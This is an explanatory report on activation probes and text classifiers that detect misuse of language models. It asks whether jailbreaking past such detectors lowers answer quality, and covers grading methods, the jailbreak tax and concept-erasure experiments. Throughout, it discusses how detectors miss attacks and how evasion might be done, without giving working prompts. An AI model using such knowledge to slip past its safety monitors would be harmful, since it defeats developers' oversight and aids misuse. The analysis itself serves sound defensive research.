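# Whether evading activation-based detectors degrades the quality of harmful outputs

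## What activation-based detectors do and why their failures might still help

An activation-based detector is a classifier that scores a language model's internal numbers for signs of harmful use. Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with, say, a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. But people keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, so developers also run detectors to catch harmful use that training fails to prevent.

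Counting every failure of an activation-based detector as a full success for the attacker may be too pessimistic. These detectors read a model's internal state, so evading one might require disturbing that state, which might make the model's answer worse. The detector would then do some good even when it doesn't fire. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what exactly the detector measures.

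### From activations to a block

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The model uses the activations to produce its answer and ordinarily then discards them.

A probe is the simplest activation-based detector, a small and often linear classifier. To build one, developers collect many prompts or exchanges, label each as harmful or harmless, run the model on them and record the activations. They then fit one weight per activation, so that the weighted sum comes out high on harmful examples and low on harmless ones:

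z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d + b

The a's are the activations at one token, the w's are the fitted weights and b is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if a toy model has three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the probe has weights 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0 and a constant of −0.5, then z is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.3 and the score is 0.79. If the developer has set a threshold of 0.7, the probe flags this input, and the system refuses, cuts the answer off or passes the exchange to a slower check.

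Two rates describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of harmful cases the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Suppose 100 harmful and 100,000 harmless conversations arrive in a day, and at a threshold of 0.7 the toy probe flags 90 of the harmful ones and 1,000 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%, but only about one in twelve flagged conversations is harmful. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.9, the probe might flag 70 harmful and 100 harmless conversations. Far fewer innocent users would be refused, but 30 harmful conversations would get through instead of 10.

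Harmless traffic vastly outnumbers harmful traffic, so developers put a high priority on avoiding false positives. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for Google DeepMind by weighting a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Users still encounter false positives. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" was enough to make the safety filters switch the user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

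A real conversation has thousands of tokens, each with its own score, and a detector's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines them. A short harmful passage barely raises the average score of a long, otherwise harmless document. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. A probe that used the highest value of a running average missed under 2%, but it wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. A more complex probe, which learns how to weight tokens and takes the highest score over short windows, missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%.

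### Probes and text classifiers

The main alternative is a text classifier, a separate model that judges the prompt, the answer or both. It uses only the text, so it can fail where the words look innocent and their meaning depends on something elsewhere in the conversation. A probe uses the activations of the model that is answering. The intuition behind probes is that a model can hardly answer a disguised request well without working out, somewhere in its layers, what the request is, and a probe may detect this.

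Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, goes further in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of its current system. It claims that an attacker can trick a model's final output but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations. The post gives no measurements to support this. The research behind it, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), supports the narrower claim that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts by red-teamers, people whom a developer asks to attack its system, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. A weighted average of the probe's and text classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than either did alone. These results are a good reason to run both kinds of detector, but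 they don't show which is harder to evade.

Probes need far less computation than text classifiers. A text classifier has to process the whole conversation again in a second model. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) reports that this adds about 25% to the cost of running the model when Claude 3.5 Haiku filters Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A probe adds only one weighted sum per token to work the model has already done. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small text classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. But probes are less flexible, because only whoever runs the model has its activations, and a probe fitted to one model does not carry over to the next.

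### What developers have tested and what they run

The 2025 work was only a test, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons, and compared them with text classifiers of several sizes. The two better probes performed about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. One uses the maximum of a running average of token scores. The team put its overhead at 0.1%, an illustrative figure because the true one would reveal confidential details of the model. The other adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the activations there, which adds about 3% overhead because the model has to process the extra text. Retraining only the model's last layer as a detector slightly beat a text classifier a quarter of the model's size. But nobody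 had attacked these detectors directly. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions that the team had transformed in set ways, and another 2,500 came from people attacking other models behind other filters. The team called for tests with adaptive attacks, which target the detector itself, before anyone relied on the results.

By January 2026 Anthropic had built the probe into a complete system. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system for a month on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on its scores, which is called a shadow deployment. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would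 have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computing of the team's earlier text classifier for whole exchanges. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers.

Red-teamers then made about 198,000 attempts to break the system over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, and an answer counted only if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that evaded the detectors but produced poor answers therefore did not count. Such attacks may account for some of the system's measured strength, and the vulnerability count does not separate them from attacks that the system blocked.

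Anthropic now uses this design against cyber misuse. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates what it flags to a trained text classifier. The decision to block depends on both verdicts.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind also worked on cyber misuse, using probes that read only the user's input. The table compares the probe they selected for further study with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model they prompted to classify text.

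| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
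| Attacks rewritten by a language model, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does remarkably well for a detector that is more than 10,000 times cheaper. Handing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the overall error below that of either detector alone, though the error bars are wide. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The percentages come from test sets, not live traffic.

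In the last row, the probe missed more than two in five of the rewritten attacks. An automatic check had confirmed that the model's answers to these attacks were harmful, but it did not grade the quality of the answers.

Anthropic has also added a detector that reuses the model's computation without being a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each response, that has the model write a brief safety assessment of the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both miss. The method has been running since June 2026. It only marks conversations for review and blocks nothing by itself,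 according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

### The argument from damaged answers

A detector can protect people by blocking an answer or by using up an attacker's time. For example, the one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's January 2026 system took 30 hours to find. This report examines the argument that evading a detector also lowers the quality of the answer, meaning how correct, complete and usable it is. The argument has four premises.

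1. Passing the detector changes the internal states from which the model computes its answer.
2. That change damages performance on demanding tasks.
3. No available way past the detector avoids the damage.
4. The damage leaves the answer below what the person needs or could get elsewhere.

Therefore the detector reduces harm even when someone evades it.

Part of premise 1 is arithmetic. A probe's score is a fixed function of the activations, so if two wordings of a request score 0.79 and 0.65, their activations must differ. But the argument works only if the difference affects something the model goes on to use. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one sum, and infinitely many sets of activations give the same sum. The change may also be tiny, since a score may only have to fall from 0.71 to 0.69 to evade the probe. To support the premise, a study would have to compare the model's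 states on the same task with and without evasion, then show that the difference carries through to the answer. If the probe reads only the prompt, as in Google DeepMind's tests, the difference would have to reach the states that form later, while the model is writing.

Damage here means worse performance, so establishing premise 2 takes an experiment in which the same model attempts the same tasks under the same grading; examining activations cannot establish it. The tasks have to be hard, because a model in a disturbed state might still recite a familiar fact but fail at a ten-step derivation. Most people who evade a detector have also had to overcome the model's refusal training, and that jailbreak may make the answer worse even when no detector is installed. The experiment therefore needs to measure the quality of jailbroken answers without a detector, and to attribute to the detector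 only the further loss of quality when the attacker also has to evade it.

Premise 3 is a universal claim, so an average will not support it. An attacker needs only one method that keeps the answer intact, and can then reuse or share it. The right evidence would be a long search by skilled people whom the testers reward for both evading the detector and getting good answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that jailbreaks differ widely in how much they reduce a model's performance, and took this as a sign that attackers can probably develop ones that reduce it less. Detectors also miss some harmful requests regardless of the attacker's skill. The toy probe missed 10 harmful conversations in 100 when nobody was trying to evade it, and the Gemini probe missed 8.6% of short attacks. Such misses involve no change to the activations, so the argument gives no reason to expect worse answers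 to those requests.

Premise 4 is the step from lost quality to reduced harm, and a percentage drop in quality is not enough to establish it. Suppose an undamaged answer would earn 90 points out of 100 on some harmful task, the person's best alternative earns 40, and evasion removes a third of the answer's quality. The weakened answer still earns 60, which is 20 points more than the alternative. This margin is what matters. People in the field call it uplift, meaning how much more someone achieves with the model's help than with another model, a search engine or a textbook. Measuring it requires trials with people on realistic tasks, and an estimate of how good an answer must be to be useful at all. If the weakened answer is good enough to be useful and still beats the alternative, the detector may still have reduced the harm, but its developer can no longer treat an evaded detection as harmless.

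## What counts as a worse harmful output and how to measure it

Researchers who test jailbreaks have often measured only whether the model refused. That cannot show whether evading a detector makes answers worse, because an excellent answer and a useless one both count as successes. An answer can pass or fail five separate tests. Take a harmless request, how to stop a kitchen tap from dripping:

1. The model does not refuse. "Of course! The kitchen is the heart of any home" passes this test, but it has nothing to do with the tap.
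2. The answer is on topic. "Taps drip when the water pressure is too low, so open the main valve further" is about the tap, but it is wrong.
3. The answer is correct. "Replace the worn part inside the tap" is true, but it leaves out which part and how to get at it.
4. The answer is complete and specific enough to act on. It names the part and the tools and gives the steps in order, starting with shutting off the water. A plumber still gains nothing from it, and neither does a tenant who can't reach the shut-off valve.
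5. The answer helps a particular person succeed. The tap stops dripping, and without the answer it would have gone on.

The quality of an output depends on its relevance, correctness and completeness. An answer can be correct but leave out steps, or it can give all ten steps precisely but include a mistake that makes the procedure fail. Uplift, which is how much the answer helps someone succeed, also depends on who is asking and what other sources they could consult.

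### From refusal phrases to reference answers

The crudest grader searches an answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that this can be badly misleading. They tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each, and graded the same answers in three ways. For attacks that rely on translation, phrase matching counted 96.0% of answers as successes, a trained classifier 62.7%, and a language model with stricter written criteria 2.7%. These attacks ranked first of the eight under phrase matching and last under the stricter criteria. The team read one model's 50 answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

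The stricter criteria come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them, and a refusal scores zero:

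score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

For example, ratings of 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness become 0.75 and 1, which average to a score of 0.875. An answer with the lowest rating for both qualities gets a score of 0, the same as a refusal.

To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers on an equivalent scale. On average, phrase matching scored the answers 0.48 higher than the human raters did, and StrongREJECT only 0.01 higher. StrongREJECT was a big improvement on the graders then in use, most of which gave too much credit to answers that neither refused nor helped. But it was most accurate on worthless answers. On answers that the raters found at least partly harmful, its average error was about 0.20, which is larger than many of the losses a study of evasion would want to detect. Averaging over many answers cancels some of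 that error, provided the grader errs in the same way on damaged and undamaged answers. StrongREJECT also rates how convincing an answer is, so a persuasive falsehood can get the top score.

Anthropic tested its first generation of text classifiers by grading red-teamers' answers against rubrics. For each test question, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, collected several answers from a model without refusal training, then had a language model turn the key points those answers shared into a rubric. The grader counted how many of these points a red-teamer's answer contained. If a rubric had 12 points and an unrestricted answer covered 8 on average, a red-teamer's answer needed at least 4 to count towards a bounty.

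The rubric usefully compares each answer with a baseline, the answer an unrestricted model would have written, but the pass mark discards much of this information. An answer with 4 points and one with 8 both pass, though the first has lost half its content. In the red-teaming programme, nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unrestricted one. No report passed on more than five when an answer had to match that detail in full. A study therefore needs the scores, not just the pass results, to measure a loss of quality.

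Counting rubric points can misjudge how helpful an answer is. Some red-teamers scored well with very long answers that covered many rubric points among many tangents, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than unrestricted ones. The rubric also includes any mistake that the unrestricted answers share, so an answer would earn a point for repeating the mistake and none for correcting it.

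*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed of these schemes. It replaces the score with five categories: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. The grader works through them in that order. It compares each answer with a reference that lists the topics a real answer must mention and the steps and details it must contain. An answer too thin to act on counts as unhelpful, so the grader checks for detail before correctness.

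Liu and colleagues tried their grader and several older ones on answers from four models under five attacks, with 200 requests in each case. Five graduate students graded the answers too. These are the averages over the 20 combinations of model and attack:

| Grader | Answers judged successful |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 70.0% |
| GPT-4, rating harmfulness | 38.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% |
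| Liu and colleagues' grader, without the reference | 18.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' grader, with the reference | 9.7% |
| Majority vote of the human graders | 11.1% |

The reference roughly halves the grader's success rate and brings it close to the human rate. This is good evidence that references help, but it doesn't show that the grader is right about any given answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two graders can have the same overall rate and still disagree about individual answers.

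Liu and colleagues also found that few of the failed attacks failed because the answer was incorrect. The most common problem was that answers had too little detail. But the study may have missed factual errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old and weak model, wrote the reference answers. The requests came from a collection that ranges from bomb-making to defamation, and no panel of five students could be expert in all of it.

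### Why a plausible wrong answer is hard to recognise

Anyone can see that a model has refused or changed the subject, but to see that a detailed technical answer is wrong, a reader must already know the right answer or try the answer out. Someone who needs a model's help to make a weapon usually doesn't know the right answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues assume that non-experts can benefit only from a reliably accurate source, because they can't check its scientific claims. Researchers can't try the answer out, since that would mean making the weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Jailbreak Tax* that judging whether a bomb design is any good takes so much expertise that even human grading is difficult.

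Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. Their raters could therefore judge the answers, but the close agreement between raters and grader is weak evidence that the grader is accurate on questions that take years of training to answer.

A language model may be no better as a judge. If it lacks the relevant knowledge, it has to grade an answer by how it reads, and if it has the same false information as the model it is grading, it will mark the error as correct. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) raises the same concern about ordinary factual questions, where a judge without a reference answer may fail to tell correct answers from plausible fabrications.

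In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate answers to harmless questions from 1 to 10, then rate versions with errors deliberately inserted into the reasoning. The average rating from Qwen3-8B fell from 8.3 to 3.8, but the average from Llama 2-7B fell only from 7.9 to 6.8. When the team rewrote sound answers in a fearful tone, intending to leave the information unchanged, Qwen3-8B rated them almost two points lower. So a judge may overlook errors and may also mistake style for quality. Today's best models would presumably do better on questions like these. But jailbroken answers often have an odd style because they are written as part of a story or a role, and a judge that marks down the style would report a loss of quality where there was none.

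For these reasons, researchers mostly use harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, when they want to measure lost quality precisely. But a multiple-choice answer can't show whether a model would have given instructions complete enough to follow. Researchers also have to assume that a loss on harmless questions would carry over to dangerous ones.

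### Jailbreak tax and evasion cost

With an answer key, the loss from a jailbreak is simple to define:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy of the answers obtained) / baseline accuracy

The baseline for the jailbreak tax is the same model's accuracy on the same questions when it has no reason to refuse them. Nikolić and colleagues, who introduced the term, first measured models on harmless questions, then made the models refuse those subjects, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. A tax of 0 means the jailbreak restored the model's full ability, and a tax of 1 means every answer was wrong.

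The drop in quality may come from the wording of the attack and have little to do with refusal. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks where there was no refusal to overcome. They applied them to harmful requests given to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, and to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusal in other models tended to lower the scores.

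In a more extreme example from Anthropic's red-teaming programme, Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave a sample of the red-teamers' prompts to a model with no refusal training and no classifiers, and only about 16% of the answers passed the rubric. They think this is because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards. A model that answers the altered question well is not internally damaged, but the attacker still doesn't get what they wanted.

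Evasion cost is the further loss from getting past a detector. Let B be the baseline accuracy, J the accuracy under the best available jailbreak when no detector is running, and E the accuracy under the best one that also evades the detector. Then:

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

evasion cost = (J − E) / B

total loss = (B − E) / B = jailbreak tax + evasion cost

If B is 80%, J is 72% and E is 60%, the jailbreak tax is 10%, the evasion cost is 15% and the total loss is 25%. Only the 15% is due to the detector. Dividing the 12-point drop from J to E by J instead of B gives 16.7%, the share of the jailbroken model's accuracy that evasion removes. This is also a valid measure, but it can't be added to the jailbreak tax, which is a share of B.

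A detector can lower the quality of harmful outputs by restricting the attacker to jailbreaks that get past it. Without the detector, the attacker can use whichever jailbreak gives the best answers. If that jailbreak also gets past the detector, the loss in quality from evasion is zero. The loss can't be negative, because every attack that works against the detector is also available when the detector is off. Running the same attack with the detector on and off would show no loss, because a detector that only reads activations doesn't alter them, so the model writes the same answer either way until the detector blocks something.

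Testers will overstate how much evasion degrades outputs if they search harder for good answers with the detector off than with it on, and understate it if they do the reverse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly account for a determined attacker by trying ten ways of prompting with each jailbreak and keeping the best score.

### Unanswered questions, easy questions and lucky guesses

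Even with an answer key and a proper baseline, the same set of answers can give very different losses depending on whether unanswered questions count. Suppose the baseline model gets 80 of 100 questions right. Under a jailbreak it answers only 60 of the 100 and gets 45 right. If only answered questions count, its accuracy is 45/60, or 75%, and the loss is (80 − 75)/80 = 6.25%. If all questions count, its accuracy is 45% and the loss is (80 − 45)/80 = 43.75%.

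Both figures are correct. The 6.25% measures how far an attacker can trust an answer once they have one, while the 43.75% measures how much of the model's ability they get by asking every question once. The difference matters because an attacker who gets a refusal can see it and rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a wrong answer isn't obvious, so they may act on it. Nikolić and colleagues count only answered questions and Zhu and colleagues count all of them, so their percentages shouldn't be compared directly.

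Counting all questions when measuring how much evasion degrades answers mixes that effect with blocking, which the measure is supposed to keep separate. Every blocked answer scores zero, so a detector that blocked half of all attempts and left the other answers undamaged would appear to have halved the quality of the answers.

Counting only answered questions avoids this, but it is fair only if those questions are as hard as the rest. In the example, the jailbroken model may have answered mostly easy ones. If the baseline model gets 57 of the same 60 questions right, the jailbreak has reduced right answers from 57 to 45, a loss of 21% rather than 6.25%. The loss on these questions is largest, at 25%, if the baseline gets all 60 right. The baseline must get at least 40 of them right, because only 40 of its 80 right answers can be to questions the jailbroken model didn't answer. If it gets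 exactly 40, the jailbroken model has improved on it by 12.5%.

The remedy is to compare the two models on the same questions, though this leaves the loss on the unanswered questions unknown. Testers could ask again until every question has an answer, but repetition introduces another bias. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. An attacker who doesn't know the subject can't pick out a right answer among the 90 the way testers with an answer key can. The number of questions also matters, because with only 60 answers, the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% is about 11 percentage points either way. An apparent fall from 80% to 75% could therefore easily be luck.

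Selection can also make evasion appear to reduce quality when it doesn't. If a probe flags detailed harmful answers more readily than vague ones, the answers that get past it will be vaguer on average, even though the probe hasn't changed any of them. Blocking the detailed answers is useful, but it is ordinary detection, and an attacker who found a reliable way past the probe might still get them.

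Guessing affects the figures on multiple-choice tests. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing will still get about 25% right. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the jailbreak tax is 20/80, or 25%. But measured from the level of guessing, accuracy has fallen from 55 points to 35, and the loss is 20/55, or 36%. In general, if c is the accuracy of pure guessing:

loss above chance = (B − J) / (B − c)

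When accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 60%, the model loses 25% of its right answers and an estimated 36% of its knowledge. The estimate assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. To score 80%, it must know about 73% of the answers, because it guesses a quarter of the remaining 27% correctly. To score 60%, it must know about 47%, which is 36% less than before. A person asking for dangerous instructions gives the model no options to choose from, so the 36% is probably the better guide to what they would lose.

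The tax that Nikolić and colleagues define does not correct for chance, which affects comparisons between their tests. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models they used, gets 79.2% on their four-option biology questions. If a jailbreak left it guessing blindly, it would still score about 25%, which is a tax of only 68%. On their mathematics questions, which have no options to choose from, guessing blindly would give a tax of about 100%. A tax of 30% therefore means more lost ability in biology than in mathematics. Correcting for chance works only for answered questions, though. A refusal scores zero, which is below chance, so if refusals count as wrong answers, the corrected loss can exceed 100%.

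## Whether hiding an internal signal must damage the task

The argument that evading a detector damages the model's answer assumes that evasion changes the states from which the model computes the answer, and that this change makes the answer worse. Whether each assumption holds depends on which signal the detector picks up. For example, someone could detect a running fridge by its hum or by the power it draws. Muffling the hum wouldn't affect the cooling, but cutting the power would stop it. Similarly, a detector of harmful use may respond to a signal that the answer depends on or to a by-product, and its accuracy doesn't show which.

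### Information in the activations and information the model uses

If a probe can predict a property of a text from a model's activations, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which probes beat chance at predicting labels that researchers had assigned to words arbitrarily, and others in which models contained grammatical information that their task didn't require.

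Their own test deletes a property from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. They ran it on BERT, an early language model from Google that predicts each word of a sentence from 768 activations in its last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it got 94% right. To delete a property, the team trained a linear classifier to predict it, then set the activations to zero along the directions the classifier used. They repeated this on the remaining activations until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Any large deletion might harm the model, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions.

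| Property deleted | Probe's accuracy beforehand | Word prediction after deletion | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role, such as subject | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed word class, such as past-tense verb | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad word class, such as verb | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
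| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect phrase boundaries in a BERT layer with about 84% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but deleting that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a layer can contain information the model no longer needs. Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT had already used it in earlier layers.

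BERT clearly uses the broad word class, because deleting it lowered performance by 32 points, while the random deletion lowered it by about 4. The result for grammatical role is much harder to interpret, because the procedure had removed 738 of the 768 directions, and a model with only 30 directions left will fail whichever 30 they are.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and added two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, which each remove about one direction per label. For grammatical role, each removed 41 directions, while the original method needed 779 deletions, many of them overlapping. The table shows word prediction after each deletion, with the random control in brackets.

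| Property deleted | Original method, repeated | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed word class | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad word class | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Most of the original loss therefore came from the crudeness of the method. Deleting grammatical role with the gentler methods lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with more than 80 for the original. But a loss remains for all three properties, and random deletions of the same size lower performance by less than half a point, so the model does rely on these properties.

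This gives some support to the two premises. However, someone who evades a detector clumsily may ruin the answer as a side effect, and a tester could easily mistake that damage for an unavoidable result of evasion.

The damage can also be uneven. In another version of the experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, then deleted the internal signal for its broad word class. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" and "a" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. An average score on a general test could therefore fail to show a severe loss in the skill a request needs, or suggest a loss when that skill is intact.

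The effect of deleting a signal also depends on the layer. When the team deleted the broad word class from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The deletion removes only what a linear classifier can find, and the later layers apparently rebuild the signal from what remains. So activations that evade a linear probe at one layer may still contain what the model needs at later ones. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that deleting negation at BERT's sixth layer cut accuracy on a related reasoning task from 59% to 45.7%. Deleting it at deeper layers improved accuracy on average, because at some of them the deletion also removed a misleading pattern.

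### The least a model has to lose

These experiments measure what particular deletions cost. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit that applies to any method. Let X be the original activations, A the concept to remove and Z what is left afterwards. If Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the amount of information about the original activations that survives. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. For example, suppose the activations have eight equally likely states, or 3 bits. The request is harmful in four states and harmless in the other four, so knowing whether it is harmful provides 1 bit. That leaves four possible states, so at most 2 bits can survive.

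The model has to lose the 1 bit that encodes whether the request is harmful, but the bound does not require it to lose anything else. A perfect deletion can leave task performance unchanged if the right answer depends only on the other 2 bits, but performance must drop if the answer depends on the deleted bit. The bound describes the best possible deletion, and for some kinds of data no method reaches it.

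Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much thoroughly deleting a concept hurts task performance. In one test they removed the author's gender from a model's activations for short biographies, while trying to keep the activations useful for predicting which of 28 professions the person had. They continued until even nonlinear classifiers could recover gender little better than chance. BERT and GPT-2 lost noticeable accuracy on professions, while two newer models, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek LLM 7B, lost less. When the method could also use the profession labels, DeepSeek's loss was only mild.

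Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and is "not necessarily an inherent real-world link" between the two properties. If that carries over to harmfulness, results from small or old models will overstate how much hiding it damages the task in today's best models. *MUtE* (2026) suggests one reason the damage can be small. It reports that many concepts in modern language models are represented as a fixed shift, so activations with the concept have the same pattern as those without it, but in a different position. Moving them back removes the concept and keeps the pattern.

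The damage depends on the data as well as the model. In a second test, Akbari and colleagues removed dialect from activations for social media messages while trying to preserve whether each message was happy or sad. They skewed the sample so that, for instance, 80% of the happy messages were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English. The more they skewed it, the more removing dialect damaged the prediction of mood. A developer can create a similar correlation by accident. If the harmful examples are all about chemistry and the harmless ones are mostly small talk, a probe trained on them will partly detect chemistry.

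These experiments differ from an attack on a deployed model in two major ways. First, the researchers edited activations directly. A person who can only send text to a model cannot do that, and the changes that text can produce may all be imprecise, which would make evasion damage the task more than erasure does. Second, the researchers were trying to remove every trace of a concept, while an attacker only needs a score below the threshold, which makes evasion less damaging than erasure. Erasure results can therefore show that a signal can be hidden inside a model with little damage to the task, but not whether a prompt can hide it that way.

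### A toy detector

A simple model brings out what has to be true for evasion to cost anything. Suppose a detector computes the score

s = a·t + b·u

where t is signal the task needs, u is signal the task doesn't need, and a and b are the weights the detector gives them. It flags a request if s is above a threshold T. An attacker can lower u, but only to some minimum m. To get past the detector they need a·t + b·m to be no higher than T, so

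t ≤ (T − b·m) / a

Let a = b = T = 1, and let the task signal t start at 1. If m = 0, the attacker can remove all of the unneeded signal and keep t at 1, so no task signal is lost. If m = 0.5, the remaining unneeded signal uses up half of the allowance, so t can be at most 0.5 and half the task signal is lost.

The loss depends just as much on the weight a. With m still at 0.5, a detector with a = 0.5 allows t to be as high as 1, so the loss disappears. If a = 0, the detector responds only to harmfulness and puts no limit on t. It blocks the attacker completely when b·m is above T and otherwise lets the answer through at full quality, so it can stop harmful answers but can't make them worse.

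The detector can therefore force a loss only if it responds to the skill itself, so it will also flag people with honest reasons to use that skill. Suppose m = 0 and the developer lowers T from 1 to 0.8. The attacker then has to give up a fifth of the task signal. But the detector also flags every legitimate expert who uses the full skill, because such an expert has t = 1 and scores at least 1 even if nothing about the request looks harmful.

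Evading a detector can degrade attackers' outputs without the detector flagging legitimate experts only if attackers trying their hardest to look innocent still look more harmful than experts who aren't trying at all. Let v be the expert's level of u. The detector passes the expert if a + b·v is no higher than T, and evading it degrades the attacker's output if a + b·m is above T. Both can hold only if v is less than m. With a = b = T = 1 and m = 0.5, an expert with v = 0 scores exactly 1 and passes, but a security analyst who pastes in malicious code to ask what it does might have v = 0.1 and be flagged.

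In cybersecurity, the gap between v and m is probably small. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful prompts in this domain are very similar to common and valuable requests from defenders, and somewhat similar to ordinary coding requests. They include harmless security questions in the probe's training data, a sensible way to avoid flagging defenders. In the toy model, this training lowers a because the probe learns to give less weight to what attackers and defenders have in common. Developers who reduce false positives this way therefore also remove the feature of the detector that would have made evasion damage the task.

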